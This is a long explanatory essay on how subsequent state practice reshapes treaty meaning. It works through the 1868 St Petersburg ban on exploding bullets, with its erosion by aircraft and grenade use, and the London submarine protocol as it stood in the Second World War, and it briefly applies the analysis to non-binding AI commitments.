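# How state practice changes weapons treaties and AI agreements when technology changes

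## How a treaty can change meaning without being amended

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Since the nineteenth century, governments have used treaties to ban certain weapons, limit the numbers of others and restrict how armies may use them. In the past few years, governments and companies have also begun to make agreements about artificial intelligence, nearly all of which are not legally binding. Negotiators write both kinds of agreement with the technology of the time in mind, but engineers keep building new machines after the wording is settled.

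Amending the text is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. Article 39 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty on how states make, interpret and end treaties, allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. If a treaty has many parties, each government usually has to ratify the new text through its own constitutional procedure, often a vote in parliament. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that does not join it, so two versions of a treaty can be in force at once. Some treaties allow quicker changes to their annexes, such as lists of substances or species, which take effect unless a party objects.

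Binder, in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, observes that treaties tend to "freeze" the law when they are adopted, which causes the most trouble in fast-moving fields such as information technology and climate. Even two parties may fail to agree on a revision. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate a solution to their disagreement over a 1977 treaty on a hydroelectric dam project. Binder notes that they had still not found one more than 25 years later.

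Formal amendment often stalls, so the working meaning of an old agreement tends to change through what its parties later do under it, say about it and accept without objection. International law has fairly detailed rules on when such conduct affects a treaty's meaning.

### Treaties, custom and political commitments

A treaty rule is written down, while customary international law is unwritten and arises from a general practice that states accept as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018), anyone who asserts a customary rule has to show the practice and the belief separately. The International Law Commission (2022), the UN body of legal experts that wrote the resolution's conclusions, gives the example of red carpets in its commentary.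 Governments roll them out for visiting heads of state, but none believes the law requires it, so the practice does not create a customary rule.

The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent. Not every state has to take part, and no fixed period needs to pass, though the Commission rejects "instant custom". The conduct of "specially affected states", those most involved in an activity or most likely to feel the effects of a rule, is indispensable. For example, nobody could establish a rule on navigation without looking at coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly. The Commission adds that the phrase does not refer to a state's relative power. This point is delicate for weapons because a new weapon affects both the few states that own it and the states that may become its targets.

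A state's failure to react to a practice may also show that it accepts the practice as law, but only if it knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and faced circumstances that called for a response. To stay outside an emerging rule, a state must object clearly and persistently while the rule is still forming. The rule does not bind such a state, called a persistent objector, for as long as it maintains the objection.

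Breaking a customary rule does not necessarily weaken it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it appears to break it but defends itself by claiming an exception within the rule. The excuses governments offer are therefore part of the evidence of whether a rule still holds.

Johnston (2024), in *Rules of change and the nature of customary international law*, contrasts custom with treaties. On this account, custom is simply the sum of practice and *opinio juris* at a given moment. Every new incident adds to that sum, so a statement of a customary rule describes it only at the time it is made. Treaty rules are harder to change. Even extensive contrary conduct does not alter a treaty's content until the parties complete an amendment or their conduct shows that they agree on a new reading.

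A political commitment is a published promise by states or companies that is not legally binding, such as a summit declaration or an AI developer's voluntary pledge. A government that breaks one may face political consequences, but breaking it does not in itself violate international law.

### Reading a treaty under Articles 31 and 32

Articles 31 and 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set out the standard method for interpreting a treaty. They reflect customary law, so courts apply them even to states that never joined the Convention and to treaties that long predate it.

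Article 31 starts from the words. An interpreter, acting in good faith, takes the ordinary meaning of the terms in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Context" has a technical sense here. It covers the whole text with its preamble and annexes, and also any agreement or instrument that the parties made or accepted in connection with the treaty's conclusion. Later events come in through paragraph 3, under which the interpreter must also take account of:

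- (a) any subsequent agreement between the parties about the interpretation of the treaty or the application of its provisions;
- (b) any subsequent practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement about its interpretation;
- (c) any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

Paragraph 4 adds that a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

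Subsequent agreement (a) and subsequent practice (b) differ in the form the parties' agreement takes. A subsequent agreement requires what the International Law Commission calls a "common act", such as a joint decision or an exchange of letters. With subsequent practice, the interpreter infers the agreement from the parties' conduct. In both cases, all the parties must agree.

Article 32 covers supplementary means of interpretation, such as the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. An interpreter may use them to confirm a reading reached under Article 31, or to settle the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to a manifestly absurd result. Practice by only some of the parties also falls under Article 32 and carries less weight.

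State practice can greatly affect how a treaty is interpreted, as one of the International Law Commission's examples from the law of war shows. Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to take "feasible precautions" to spare civilians. A separate 1980 protocol on mines and booby-traps defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Many states copied that wording into their military manuals as a general definition, and it has become an accepted interpretation of the 1977 text without any amendment.

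The Commission describes interpretation under Articles 31 and 32 as "a single combined operation", in which the interpreter weighs text, purpose and later practice together rather than turning to the next only when the last one fails. The weight of later practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it.

### Whose conduct counts, and what silence means

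The Commission set out the details in thirteen conclusions, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018). The Assembly took note of them and encouraged their circulation. The conclusions are not binding, but they summarize a large body of court decisions.

Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 5, subsequent practice means the conduct of a party to the treaty, through its government, legislature, courts or other organs. Private conduct does not count, although it may help in assessing what the states have done. The Commission cites a decision of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal about settlement talks between Bank Markazi, an Iranian state entity, and a group of American banks. The tribunal could attribute Bank Markazi's conduct to Iran but could not attribute the American banks'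 conduct to the United States, so the banks' dealings were not a practice of both parties. A private body's conduct can count if a state has authorised it to exercise governmental functions. Otherwise, an arms manufacturer or AI developer cannot change a treaty's meaning through its own conduct, however settled, and the interpreter has to look at how governments responded to that conduct.

Conclusion 10 defines the agreement that paragraph 3 of Article 31 requires as a common understanding of the treaty that the parties are aware of and accept. The agreement need not be legally binding. Not every party has to act on it, because silence may amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), France had clearly asserted sovereignty over a disputed border area, and the International Court of Justice counted Thailand's failure to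 respond against it. In the *Beagle Channel* arbitration, Chile had openly exercised jurisdiction over certain islands based on an 1881 treaty. Argentina knew of those acts and did not react, and the arbitrators took its silence as support for Chile's reading.

Tribunals do not readily infer acceptance from silence. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has looked for some way the silent party learned of the practice, such as a notification or a forum where others discussed it. It has refused to infer acceptance merely because a party had access to a published court judgment. Widespread practice alone is not enough either. In response to a claim that 76 members shared a practice, a WTO panel said this would prove only that a considerable number of members had taken that approach.

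Once the parties have agreed on how to read a treaty, one of them normally cannot abandon that reading on its own, because good faith protects the expectations the reading created. If a party clearly disavows the reading, however, any practice after that carries much less weight.

When a treaty has a hundred or more members, they are most likely to agree on its meaning at a meeting of all of them. The International Law Commission's Conclusion 11 covers these conferences of parties. A conference decision counts as a subsequent agreement in so far as it expresses agreement in substance on the treaty's interpretation, whatever the decision's form. Adoption by consensus is enough if the members agree in substance. The International Law Commission cites the shared interpretations that review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention adopt, and an International Court of Justice ruling on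 whaling. The Court accepted that the International Whaling Commission's recommendations do not bind its members, but held that they may be relevant to interpretation when the members adopt them by consensus or unanimously.

Conferences of the parties are a practical substitute for amendment, but they can leave parliaments out. Binder points out that in the climate regime, where the parties meet every year, government delegates now agree on obligations and next steps, generally without parliamentary approval.

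### Words that evolve: tourists on the San Juan River

Some treaty terms leave room for their meaning to change. Lawyers distinguish a contemporaneous reading, which gives a term the meaning it had when the parties concluded the treaty, from an evolutive reading, which gives it the meaning it has when someone applies it. Under Conclusion 8, later agreements and practice may help show whether the parties can be presumed to have intended a term to evolve, but neither reading is preferred. In the decisions the Commission reviews, courts have mostly kept the original meaning of specific terms, such as "water-parting" or "main channel", and let the meaning of general ones, such as "natural resources" in trade law, change over time.

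A river dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua is the best worked example. An 1858 boundary treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the whole San Juan River. It gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio" on the roughly 140-kilometre stretch where the Costa Rican bank forms the border. In the 1990s Nicaragua began charging fees for passengers on Costa Rican boats and making the boats stop at army posts. Costa Rica sued in 2005. One question was whether the right covered boats carrying tourists, because Nicaragua said there was no tourism in the area in 1858.

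The first of Nicaragua's two defences was to translate the disputed phrase as "with articles of trade", which would confine the right to cargo. The International Court of Justice (2009) rejected this translation because the phrase continues "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", which makes no sense after "articles" but does after Costa Rica's translation, "for the purposes of commerce". Other evidence also supported Costa Rica's translation. The treaty used "objetos" in the abstract sense in another article. An unratified 1857 treaty between the same states had said "artículos de comercio", so the drafters had a term for goods and had dropped it. In 1887, when both governments sent English translations of the treaty to an arbitrator, each had written "for the purposes of commerce".

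Nicaragua argued in the alternative that, even if the phrase referred to purposes, "commerce" in 1858 meant trade in goods and excluded services. Boats were already carrying passengers on the river at a profit, it said, but nobody then called that commerce, and the treaty had to be read as its drafters understood it. Costa Rica argued for a much broader meaning, relying on a nineteenth-century dictionary that gave "comercio" the second sense of communication and dealings between peoples. That sense would have covered visits between riverside villages and trips by public officials.

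The Court found Costa Rica's reading too broad because it would have made the words "for the purposes of commerce" limit almost nothing. It agreed with Nicaragua that interpretation looks for the parties' common intention at the time of the treaty, but it named two situations in which a later meaning can prevail. In the first, the parties' subsequent practice shows that they have tacitly agreed to depart from their original intent. In the second, the parties intended from the start that a term's content should evolve, so the modern meaning respects that intention.

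The judges took the second approach. When parties use a generic term whose meaning they know is likely to change, in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration, a court presumes as a general rule that they meant the term to evolve. "Comercio" referred to a class of activity, and the 1858 treaty created a permanent regime, so the judges applied the word's present meaning. Carrying people for more than a token price is commercial today, and the right therefore extended to tourist boats. It did not extend to government vessels providing non-commercial public services.

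Judge Skotnikov disagreed with the presumption but reached the same result from the parties' conduct. Costa Rican operators had carried tourists on the river for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had never protested and had consistently allowed it. The International Law Commission cites both opinions. The choice of approach matters when a technology is very new, because Skotnikov's requires years of conduct that the other side has seen and tolerated. The presumption requires no later practice, only a suitably general word in a treaty meant to last, so it can cover an invention on the day it appears. Neither approach helps much with a clause that names a particular device or measurement.

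### Whether practice can modify a treaty

Interpretation settles what a treaty's text means, while modification changes the obligation itself. Whether subsequent practice can modify a treaty is the most contested question in this area, and it goes back to the drafting of the Vienna Convention. Article 38 of the International Law Commission's draft allowed the parties' practice to modify a treaty if it established their agreement to do so. Delegates at the 1968 Vienna conference deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions.

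Conclusion 7 reflects that history. It presumes that parties intend their later agreements and practice to interpret their treaty, not to amend it, and it adds that modification by practice "has not been generally recognized". The International Law Commission gives several reasons for its caution. Parties should not use informal means to avoid the amendment procedure in their treaty. Several states at Vienna worried that a government able to modify a treaty by conduct could bypass its parliament, contrary to their constitutions, and the Commission thinks this concern has since grown. Treaty relations would also become less stable if courts could easily find that practice had modified a treaty. The International Court of Justice has said that a change in treaty title through acquiescence "cannot be wholly precluded as a possibility in law", but according to the commentary it has never expressly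 found that practice modified a treaty.

The European Court of Human Rights has been bolder. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects life but makes an exception for the death penalty. Article 3 forbids inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, but it was hard to read as a ban on executions as long as the exception stood. In *Öcalan v. Turkey* (2005), the court confirmed that an established practice among the member states could amend the Convention. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010), it noted that all but two member states had signed a protocol against the death penalty in all circumstances, that all but three of the signatories had ratified it, and that states were consistently observing a moratorium on executions. The court found these facts "strongly indicative" that Article 2 had been amended, and held that its wording no longer prevented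 Article 3 from applying to the death penalty.

It is doubtful how far this applies beyond the European Court of Human Rights. That court has long treated its Convention as a "living instrument", whereas WTO rules expressly forbid rulings that add to or diminish members' obligations. The Commission concludes that the effect of practice depends first on the treaty itself. The facts were also unusual, because the practice ran alongside a formal protocol that almost every member had signed. A weapons treaty whose members have merely grown used to a new device has no such protocol to support a change in meaning.

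Buga's *Modification of Treaties by Subsequent Practice* (2018) takes the contrary view. Buga argues that practice starts out as evidence of what the parties originally meant, but over time may show their present understanding instead, and may diverge so far from the text that it can no longer be called interpretation. Buga does not see the deletion of Article 38 as an obstacle, and many other writers agree that the delegates of 1968 chose not to regulate the matter and so left it to customary law. Chigara likewise criticizes the image of treaties as "solemn oaths", arguing that recent examples of treaty implementation do not support it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof makes the related argument that later custom can modify a treaty. Murphy, whom the Commission cites, takes the other side, stressing the solemnity with which states conclude a treaty and the informality of practice.

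Much of this disagreement is about labels. The Commission concedes that states and courts give the parties wide scope to agree on an interpretation, even one that may go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, so a change that Buga would call modification can often pass as a generous interpretation. The label matters most in domestic law, where a parliament may have a right to vote on an amendment but not on an interpretation. It matters less between the parties, since both sides of the debate insist that the practice must rest on the agreement of all the parties. Neither side would accept a new reading that one party announces without the others' consent.

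### Disuse, and promises outside treaty law

Practice may also end a rule. Under desuetude, a rule lapses when the parties have gone so long without applying it, and with so little complaint, that nobody regards it as binding any longer, even though the text remains. The usual explanation is again consent, in this case consent to abandon the rule, inferred from the parties' behavior. Johnston holds that contrary practice has this effect on a treaty only "in extreme cases". Violations alone do not meet that standard. If other parties protest, or the violators deny the facts or plead an exception, the parties are still using the rule to judge conduct.

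None of these doctrines applies directly to political commitments. The Vienna Convention governs treaties, which it defines as written agreements between states under international law. A summit declaration is not a treaty, and when companies make the promise, the participants are not states. Following a political commitment does not by itself create customary law either, because, as the International Law Commission explains, practice that states feel legally free to follow or disregard does not create such law. A participant can also reword or abandon its own pledge without any ratification. The dispute over modification therefore has no real counterpart for these commitments, which contain no binding obligation to modify and often have no amendment procedure to bypass.

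The treaty rules still supply useful questions by analogy, such as whether all the participants shared the later reading or only one announced it, whether the others knew of it and could have been expected to object, and whether the conduct was that of a government or of a firm that no government had endorsed. A political text can also have legal effects on a treaty. Because an agreement on interpretation need not be binding, a purely political declaration may count as a subsequent agreement if all the parties to an existing treaty use it to state how they read that treaty. An arbitral tribunal in a dispute between the United States and the United Kingdom over Heathrow airport charges took a similar view of memorandums of understanding, which it called "a potentially important aid to interpretation" but not an independent source of rights and duties.

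## Exploding bullets and the arrival of aircraft

In 1868 a group of mostly European governments promised not to fire small exploding projectiles at one another's troops. Their treaty is the oldest modern ban on a particular weapon. It is still in force and has never been amended, but most armies now carry ammunition that its wording forbids. Fifty years after the treaty was made, pilots were firing such projectiles at enemy aircraft, and hardly any government objected. A narrower rule of customary law has developed in place of the original ban. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, disagree about the limits of this newer rule.

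### The 1868 Declaration and its 400-gram line

In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface, chiefly to blow up ammunition wagons, according to the Swedish legal database lagen.nu (*St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*). Other armies had similar rounds. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) describes one that a British major, Fosbery, created to help troops judge distances in steep mountains. Fosbery noted that soldiers could also fire it at the enemy, with a "strong moral effect". In 1867 the Russians changed their bullet so that it exploded in soft tissue too, which made it a weapon against people. Tsar Alexander II then called for international regulation.

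Delegates from sixteen states, including every major military power except Spain, met in St Petersburg. Britain and France were reluctant to accept a broad rule on new weapons. The British argued that regulation would hold back weapons development and that it was unwise to regulate inventions nobody could foresee. The Swedish delegation similarly said that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". The delegates confined their general principle to the preamble and limited the binding rule to small explosive or inflammable projectiles. They banned these projectiles completely, although Russia had argued for a partial ban.

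In the ICRC's text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the preamble states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. It adds that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that aim and are contrary to the laws of humanity. The parties therefore agreed not to use, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grams that explodes or carries inflammable material.

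According to *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of an ICRC study first published in 2005, 400 grams was the weight of the smallest artillery shell of the time. Trobec calls the figure an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition, but weight was a convenient stand-in for a difference in their effects. A shell bursting among troops could disable several men, while an exploding rifle bullet hit one man, whom a solid bullet would have disabled anyway, so the explosion added only suffering.

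The ban applied only in wars between the parties, and it lapsed as soon as an outsider joined either side. Professor Scott Keefer, whom Trobec quotes, sees this as a sign that humanity was not the delegates' only concern, since the ban left most of mankind unprotected. In the last clause, the parties reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever someone drew up a "precise proposition" in view of scientific improvements in armament, so as to keep their principles and reconcile them with the needs of war.

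### Aircraft and the 1923 air rules

Aircraft posed a problem that the delegates had not considered. First World War aircraft were mostly fabric stretched over a frame, and a solid rifle bullet could pass straight through one without bringing it down. An incendiary bullet could set fire to the fuel, or to the hydrogen in an airship or observation balloon. The machine guns on early fighters fired bullets weighing a small fraction of 400 grams, so the ban covered any exploding or burning round they could use.

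The belligerents still used such rounds. According to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, exploding anti-aircraft bullets date to the First World War, and lighter grenades and exploding bullets for use against equipment followed, all "without any objection". Nils Melzer, whom Trobec cites, says slightly more cautiously that the practice went mostly unprotested.

That lack of protest is better evidence of what governments thought customary law allowed than of how they read the 1868 Declaration. Japan, which had never joined the Declaration, entered the war against Germany in August 1914. Under the clause on non-parties, the ban then stopped binding the parties, so a pilot who fired explosive bullets after that date broke no treaty obligation.

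Governments first tried to put the new practice into writing in the winter of 1922–23, when jurists from six countries met at The Hague to draft rules for radio and aircraft in war. *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* records that Wainwright, the acting Secretary of War, told the Secretary of State that Army representatives had written the American draft after consulting officials from the State and Navy departments.

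Article 18 of the *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), in the ICRC's text, allows belligerents to use "tracer projectiles, whether incendiary or explosive, by or against an aircraft". It expressly includes parties to the St Petersburg Declaration. Tracers burn visibly in flight so that a gunner can correct his aim. Taken literally, this wording would allow explosive and incendiary rounds only if they are also tracers. A more familiar English version lists tracer, incendiary and explosive projectiles separately, and the US government later read the article in that broader sense. Neither version limits what an aircraft may shoot at, so a pilot could use explosive rounds against soldiers on the ground as well as against other aircraft.

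If all the parties to the 1868 Declaration had adopted Article 18, it would have been the kind of further understanding that the Declaration's last clause provided for. But six countries could not adopt it for the rest, and according to lagen.nu the rules never took legally binding form. The same entry quotes a standard textbook that calls them "an authoritative attempt to clarify and formulate rules of law" on aircraft in war. Article 18 is therefore evidence of what the six countries' experts were ready to permit, but it did not change the treaty.

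### From aircraft to grenade launchers

Explosive rounds then spread beyond air combat. Ground troops needed them against light armoured vehicles, because a round that pierces the armour and then explodes or burns inside does damage that a solid bullet cannot. Armies mounted 20 mm automatic cannon on vehicles and helicopters, and soldiers have widely used 40 mm grenades fired from launchers since the Vietnam War. Trobec finds a significant number of explosive projectiles under 400 grams in a 2024 handbook from the ammunition maker Nammo, some for use against equipment and others against people.

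Trobec summarizes the legal scholar Ruys's account of how far this practice moved the rule. In air warfare, states used explosive ammunition even against people. On the ground, states accepted explosive rounds against equipment, as well as explosive anti-personnel projectiles that do not need to hit someone to go off, such as grenades. On this view, customary law now mostly bans "single-enemy" explosive bullets, which can disable only the person they hit. Germany's military manual takes a similar position.

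Ruys developed the argument while examining the XM25, a hand-held weapon that the US Army began field-testing in 2010. Its rounds explode in mid-air at a programmed distance. Just Security's *British Forces Hit the Islamic State With ‘the Punisher’* discusses reports that British special forces used it in the Libyan city of Sirte against fighters sheltering behind walls. The XM25's 25 mm round is anti-personnel, so the need to destroy machines cannot justify it. Its defenders have to rely on its ability to burst in the air and wound several people, as an artillery shell does.

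### Rule 78 and the American objection

At the request of states, the ICRC spent nearly ten years compiling its study of customary law, which sets out 161 rules. Rule 78 reads, "The anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body is prohibited." Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck apply it to both wars between states and civil wars. They cite several later texts that repeated the 1868 ban, including the Brussels Declaration and the Oxford Manual, and a commission on responsibility after the First World War that listed the use of explosive bullets as a war crime. They acknowledge that later practice "modified" the prohibition.

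In November 2006 the legal adviser of the US State Department and the general counsel of the Defense Department sent the ICRC a letter criticizing the study. In the published version, *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*, Bellinger and Haynes (2007) agree that bullets designed to explode in the human body are illegal. They object that Rule 78 goes further because it depends on what a bullet does rather than on what its makers designed it to do. They distinguish between bullets that almost always explode in the body, those that foreseeably might in normal use, and those that rarely do. In their view, states have accepted a ban on the first group at most.

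They also object to the phrase "anti-personnel use". They write that all the states that fought in the Second World War used explosive ammunition against both equipment and people, and that aircraft have strafed enemy troops in every conflict involving aircraft since the First World War. A ban on firing such rounds at people would contradict decades of state practice.

Finally, the two lawyers criticized the study's evidence, which they searched for both state practice and *opinio juris*. Of eleven military manuals, they counted six with unqualified bans. Of six countries' laws, they thought three supported the rule as written. Italy's, for example, did not because it makes an exception for air and anti-air systems. At most two of the sources relied on customary law. The only battlefield example was an accusation by the Yugoslav army that Slovene forces had used explosive bullets.

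The study describes the nineteen states that had joined the 1868 Declaration by 1869 as most of those then in existence, but Bellinger and Haynes say they were less than half, with only Brazil from the Western Hemisphere and none from Africa or East Asia. They quote two participants in a 1974 expert meeting in Lucerne who concluded that the Declaration could no longer "be interpreted literally" and served mainly to illustrate the principle against unnecessary suffering.

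Henckaerts (2007), a co-author of the study writing in a personal capacity, replied in *Customary International Humanitarian Law* that the study left out the word "designed" because it would require proof of what the designer intended. Henckaerts argues that if a bullet foreseeably explodes in the body in normal use, it does so because of its design, even if nobody specifically wanted that result. He also defends the study's general method. He argues that a military manual can represent many instances of practice because it shapes what thousands of soldiers do, and that the daily non-use of a banned weapon supports the ban even though it is hard to count. He adds that battlefield conduct alone does not settle the law, because other governments' reactions show whether they regard that conduct as lawful.

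On strafing, Henckaerts answers that the Americans listed ammunition that "may have tended" to explode in the body without showing that it did. This criticism is fair, but most of the American argument still holds. A pilot who fires high-explosive cannon shells at troops can expect some to burst inside the people they hit, and governments have rarely treated that as a war crime. The American lawyers are less convincing when they treat the small number of recorded battlefield incidents as a defect in the rule, because there will be few incidents to record if armies obey a ban on a bullet.

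### What the 12.7 mm tests measured

In practice, the dispute over design and effect was about the 12.7 mm (.50 calibre) Raufoss multipurpose round, which Nammo makes for use against equipment and soldiers fire from heavy machine guns. In 1998 the Swiss Ballistic Test Range at Thun fired such ammunition into a material that simulates human tissue, to see whether it would detonate. The study's commentary on Rule 78 reports that "certain 12.7mm bullets exploded" there.

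Bellinger and Haynes call this an ICRC test and dismiss its method, results and conclusions as flawed. They also complain that the study left out a second test, held at Thun in 1999 with ICRC members as observers, which did not lead its participants to class the round as one that explodes in the body. Henckaerts replies that the Swiss range, not the ICRC, conducted both tests, and that it followed internationally accepted protocols. He does not dispute the American account of the 1999 conclusions.

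The 1998 result shows that the round can detonate in simulated tissue. For Henckaerts, what matters is whether it foreseeably does so in normal use, so the value of a test depends on how closely it matches real ranges, angles and equipment. Bellinger and Haynes similarly argue that the set-up ignored the weapon that fires the bullet and the context of its use. But their main legal standard is what the designers built the round to do, which no firing test can establish. Australia's defence lawyers reviewed the ammunition in January 2001 and found it lawful. Norway, where Nammo has its headquarters, told a conference that year that several factors count, including the intended use.

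The British military manual applies a design standard. Trobec reports that it treats explosive weapons designed solely for use against people as unlawful, but allows .50 calibre and 20 mm explosive rounds for destroying equipment, even if they incidentally wound people.

### Purpose or convenience

The 400-gram limit no longer constrains anyone. Its disappearance is hard to explain as interpretation, because the ban covers "any projectile" below a stated weight and contains no general word whose meaning could have evolved. Given the International Law Commission's caution about modifying treaties by practice, it is safer to say that a newer customary rule has displaced the unamended text in practice. The preamble has lasted better, since its principle against useless suffering shaped later weapons law. The central prohibition has also survived, and even the American critics accept that armies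 may not use a bullet designed to explode inside a person.

Trobec argues that the delegates always meant this central prohibition. An ordinary bullet wounds with the kinetic energy from its propellant. An explosive bullet adds the energy of its explosion, so when it strikes a person and then explodes, one of the two is superfluous. The argument fits aircraft and armoured vehicles well, because there the explosion achieves something that a solid bullet cannot. It also fits grenades, which can disable several people. In these cases state practice kept the reason for the 1868 rule but dropped the weight threshold used to express it.

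Strafing fits the preamble less well, because a high-explosive shell that kills one soldier in the open causes the injury that the preamble condemns. The practical excuse is that a pilot cannot change ammunition mid-attack. Governments gave Article 18 its broad scope because they wanted freedom of action in the air, and no humanitarian reason required it. The major military powers all needed the same ammunition at about the same time, so few had any interest in protesting.

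The part of the ban that survived was also the easiest to keep. A US legal review that Bellinger and Haynes quote states that an exploding projectile designed exclusively for use against people would be unlawful "as there is no military purpose for it". States might have avoided such projectiles without any law. The legal reviews of the Raufoss round are better evidence that the rule still matters. American and Australian officials defended the ammunition as lawful under the rule, and nobody in the exchange claimed that soldiers may fire any ammunition that is effective. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a government that defends its conduct as lawful under a rule confirms that rule, even while it argues for a narrow version.

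## Submarines and the duty to rescue merchant crews

Unlike the drafters of the 1868 Declaration, who could not have planned for aircraft, the naval powers that met in London in 1930 knew what submarines could do. German submarines had sunk over 5,000 Allied and neutral ships in the First World War, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). The powers agreed that a submarine attacking a merchant ship must follow the same rules as a surface warship. Almost every country that fought in the Second World War accepted this rule, but the main submarine powers on both sides broke it during the war. The protocol containing the rule is still in force, and lawyers disagree about whether the wartime conduct changed it, ended it or only violated it.

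### From prize law to the 1936 protocol

Under the older law, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but merchant ships and their crews counted as civilian. Robertson's *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* explains that a warship could only capture an enemy merchant ship as a "prize", and a court in the captor's country then decided whether to confiscate it. The captor could destroy the prize only in special circumstances, usually when it could not bring the ship into port, and only after moving the passengers, crew and ship's papers to safety.

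At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine. The other powers refused, but they joined Britain in a draft treaty that applied the old rules to submarines and treated violators like pirates. Under these rules, a submarine that could not capture a ship lawfully had to let it go. The powers acknowledged in the draft that submarines could not in practice attack trade without breaking the rules.

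Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* reports that the Italian delegate to the conference, Schanzer, suggested defining "merchant craft". Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, replied that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only confuse it. The treaty left the term undefined, and it never took effect because France did not ratify it.

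The same powers tried again in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Article 22 requires submarines to follow the rules for surface vessels. A warship may not sink or disable a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if nearby land or another ship makes them safe in the prevailing sea and weather. The 1930 text dropped the criminal penalty of 1922, as Dönitz's defence later pointed out at Nuremberg, in a speech published by Harvard Law School.

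The jurists who drafted Article 22 also partly answered Schanzer by recording in their report that "merchant vessel" did not include a ship taking part in hostilities in a way that made it lose its immunity. They did not say what kind of participation had this effect.

The rest of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but the signatories had already copied Article 22 word for word into a separate protocol with no time limit. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties. Robertson counts eleven signatories and 37 other states that joined before war broke out in 1939, including every later belligerent except Romania. In June 1935, before the protocol existed, the First Lord of the Admiralty told the UK Parliament (1935) that Germany had said it would accept the submarine rules whether or not the other powers did.

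The parties soon began enforcing the rule against others. When submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning during the Spanish Civil War, the leading European powers other than Germany and Italy agreed at Nyon to attack such submarines and, if possible, destroy them.

### Why compliance was dangerous

A cruiser could stop a freighter, send over a boarding party and take the crew on board. A submarine of the 1930s had to surface to do any of this, losing the concealment that protected it. Its hull was thin, and a single shell hole could prevent it from diving again, so even a freighter with one old gun was a threat. The most common German type carried about fifty men in cramped quarters. It had no room for a freighter's crew and no sailors to spare for taking a captured ship into port. Far out in the Atlantic, the clause on lifeboats ruled out the only alternative, which was to put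 the crew in their lifeboats.

Radio and aircraft made it more dangerous for a submarine to wait while a merchant crew lowered its boats. The ship could report the submarine's position during the wait, and an aircraft might arrive before the submarine had finished.

Britain then drew merchant ships into its defence against submarines. A 1938 handbook allowed their captains to fire first once the enemy began sinking merchant ships without warning. After war broke out, the Admiralty armed merchant ships, escorted many of them in convoys and ordered them to report submarine sightings. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had told them to ram German submarines if they could.

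A commander could still have obeyed the protocol by letting the ship pass, but following the rule meant largely giving up submarine warfare against trade. This suited Britain, which had a powerful surface fleet and depended on imports. The lawyer Julius Stone, whom Robertson quotes, thought it futile for powers that controlled the surface to expect weaker navies to accept such a bargain.

### What the navies did

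Germany began the war under the rule, and its navy copied the protocol into the prize code it gave submarine commanders. By 17 October 1939, about six weeks into the war, it had ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. It also declared large parts of the North Atlantic an operational zone, where it accepted no responsibility for damage to any ship, including neutral ones.

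On 8 May 1940, during the fighting over Norway, the British Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark. That summer Britain also began requiring ships to hold a British warrant to use any facilities in Commonwealth ports, which pushed many neutral ships into working for the Allied war effort.

The United States had condemned German submarine warfare in the First World War. At the Washington conference, its delegation had presented a report predicting that the American people would bring down any administration that tried unlimited submarine warfare. On 7 December 1941, immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Chief of Naval Operations sent the Pacific Fleet a secret order: "EXECUTE AGAINST JAPAN UNRESTRICTED AIR AND SUBMARINE WARFARE." Mallison and Mallison point out that a secret order gave neutral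 ships no warning, though few neutral ships other than Soviet ones were sailing in the Pacific.

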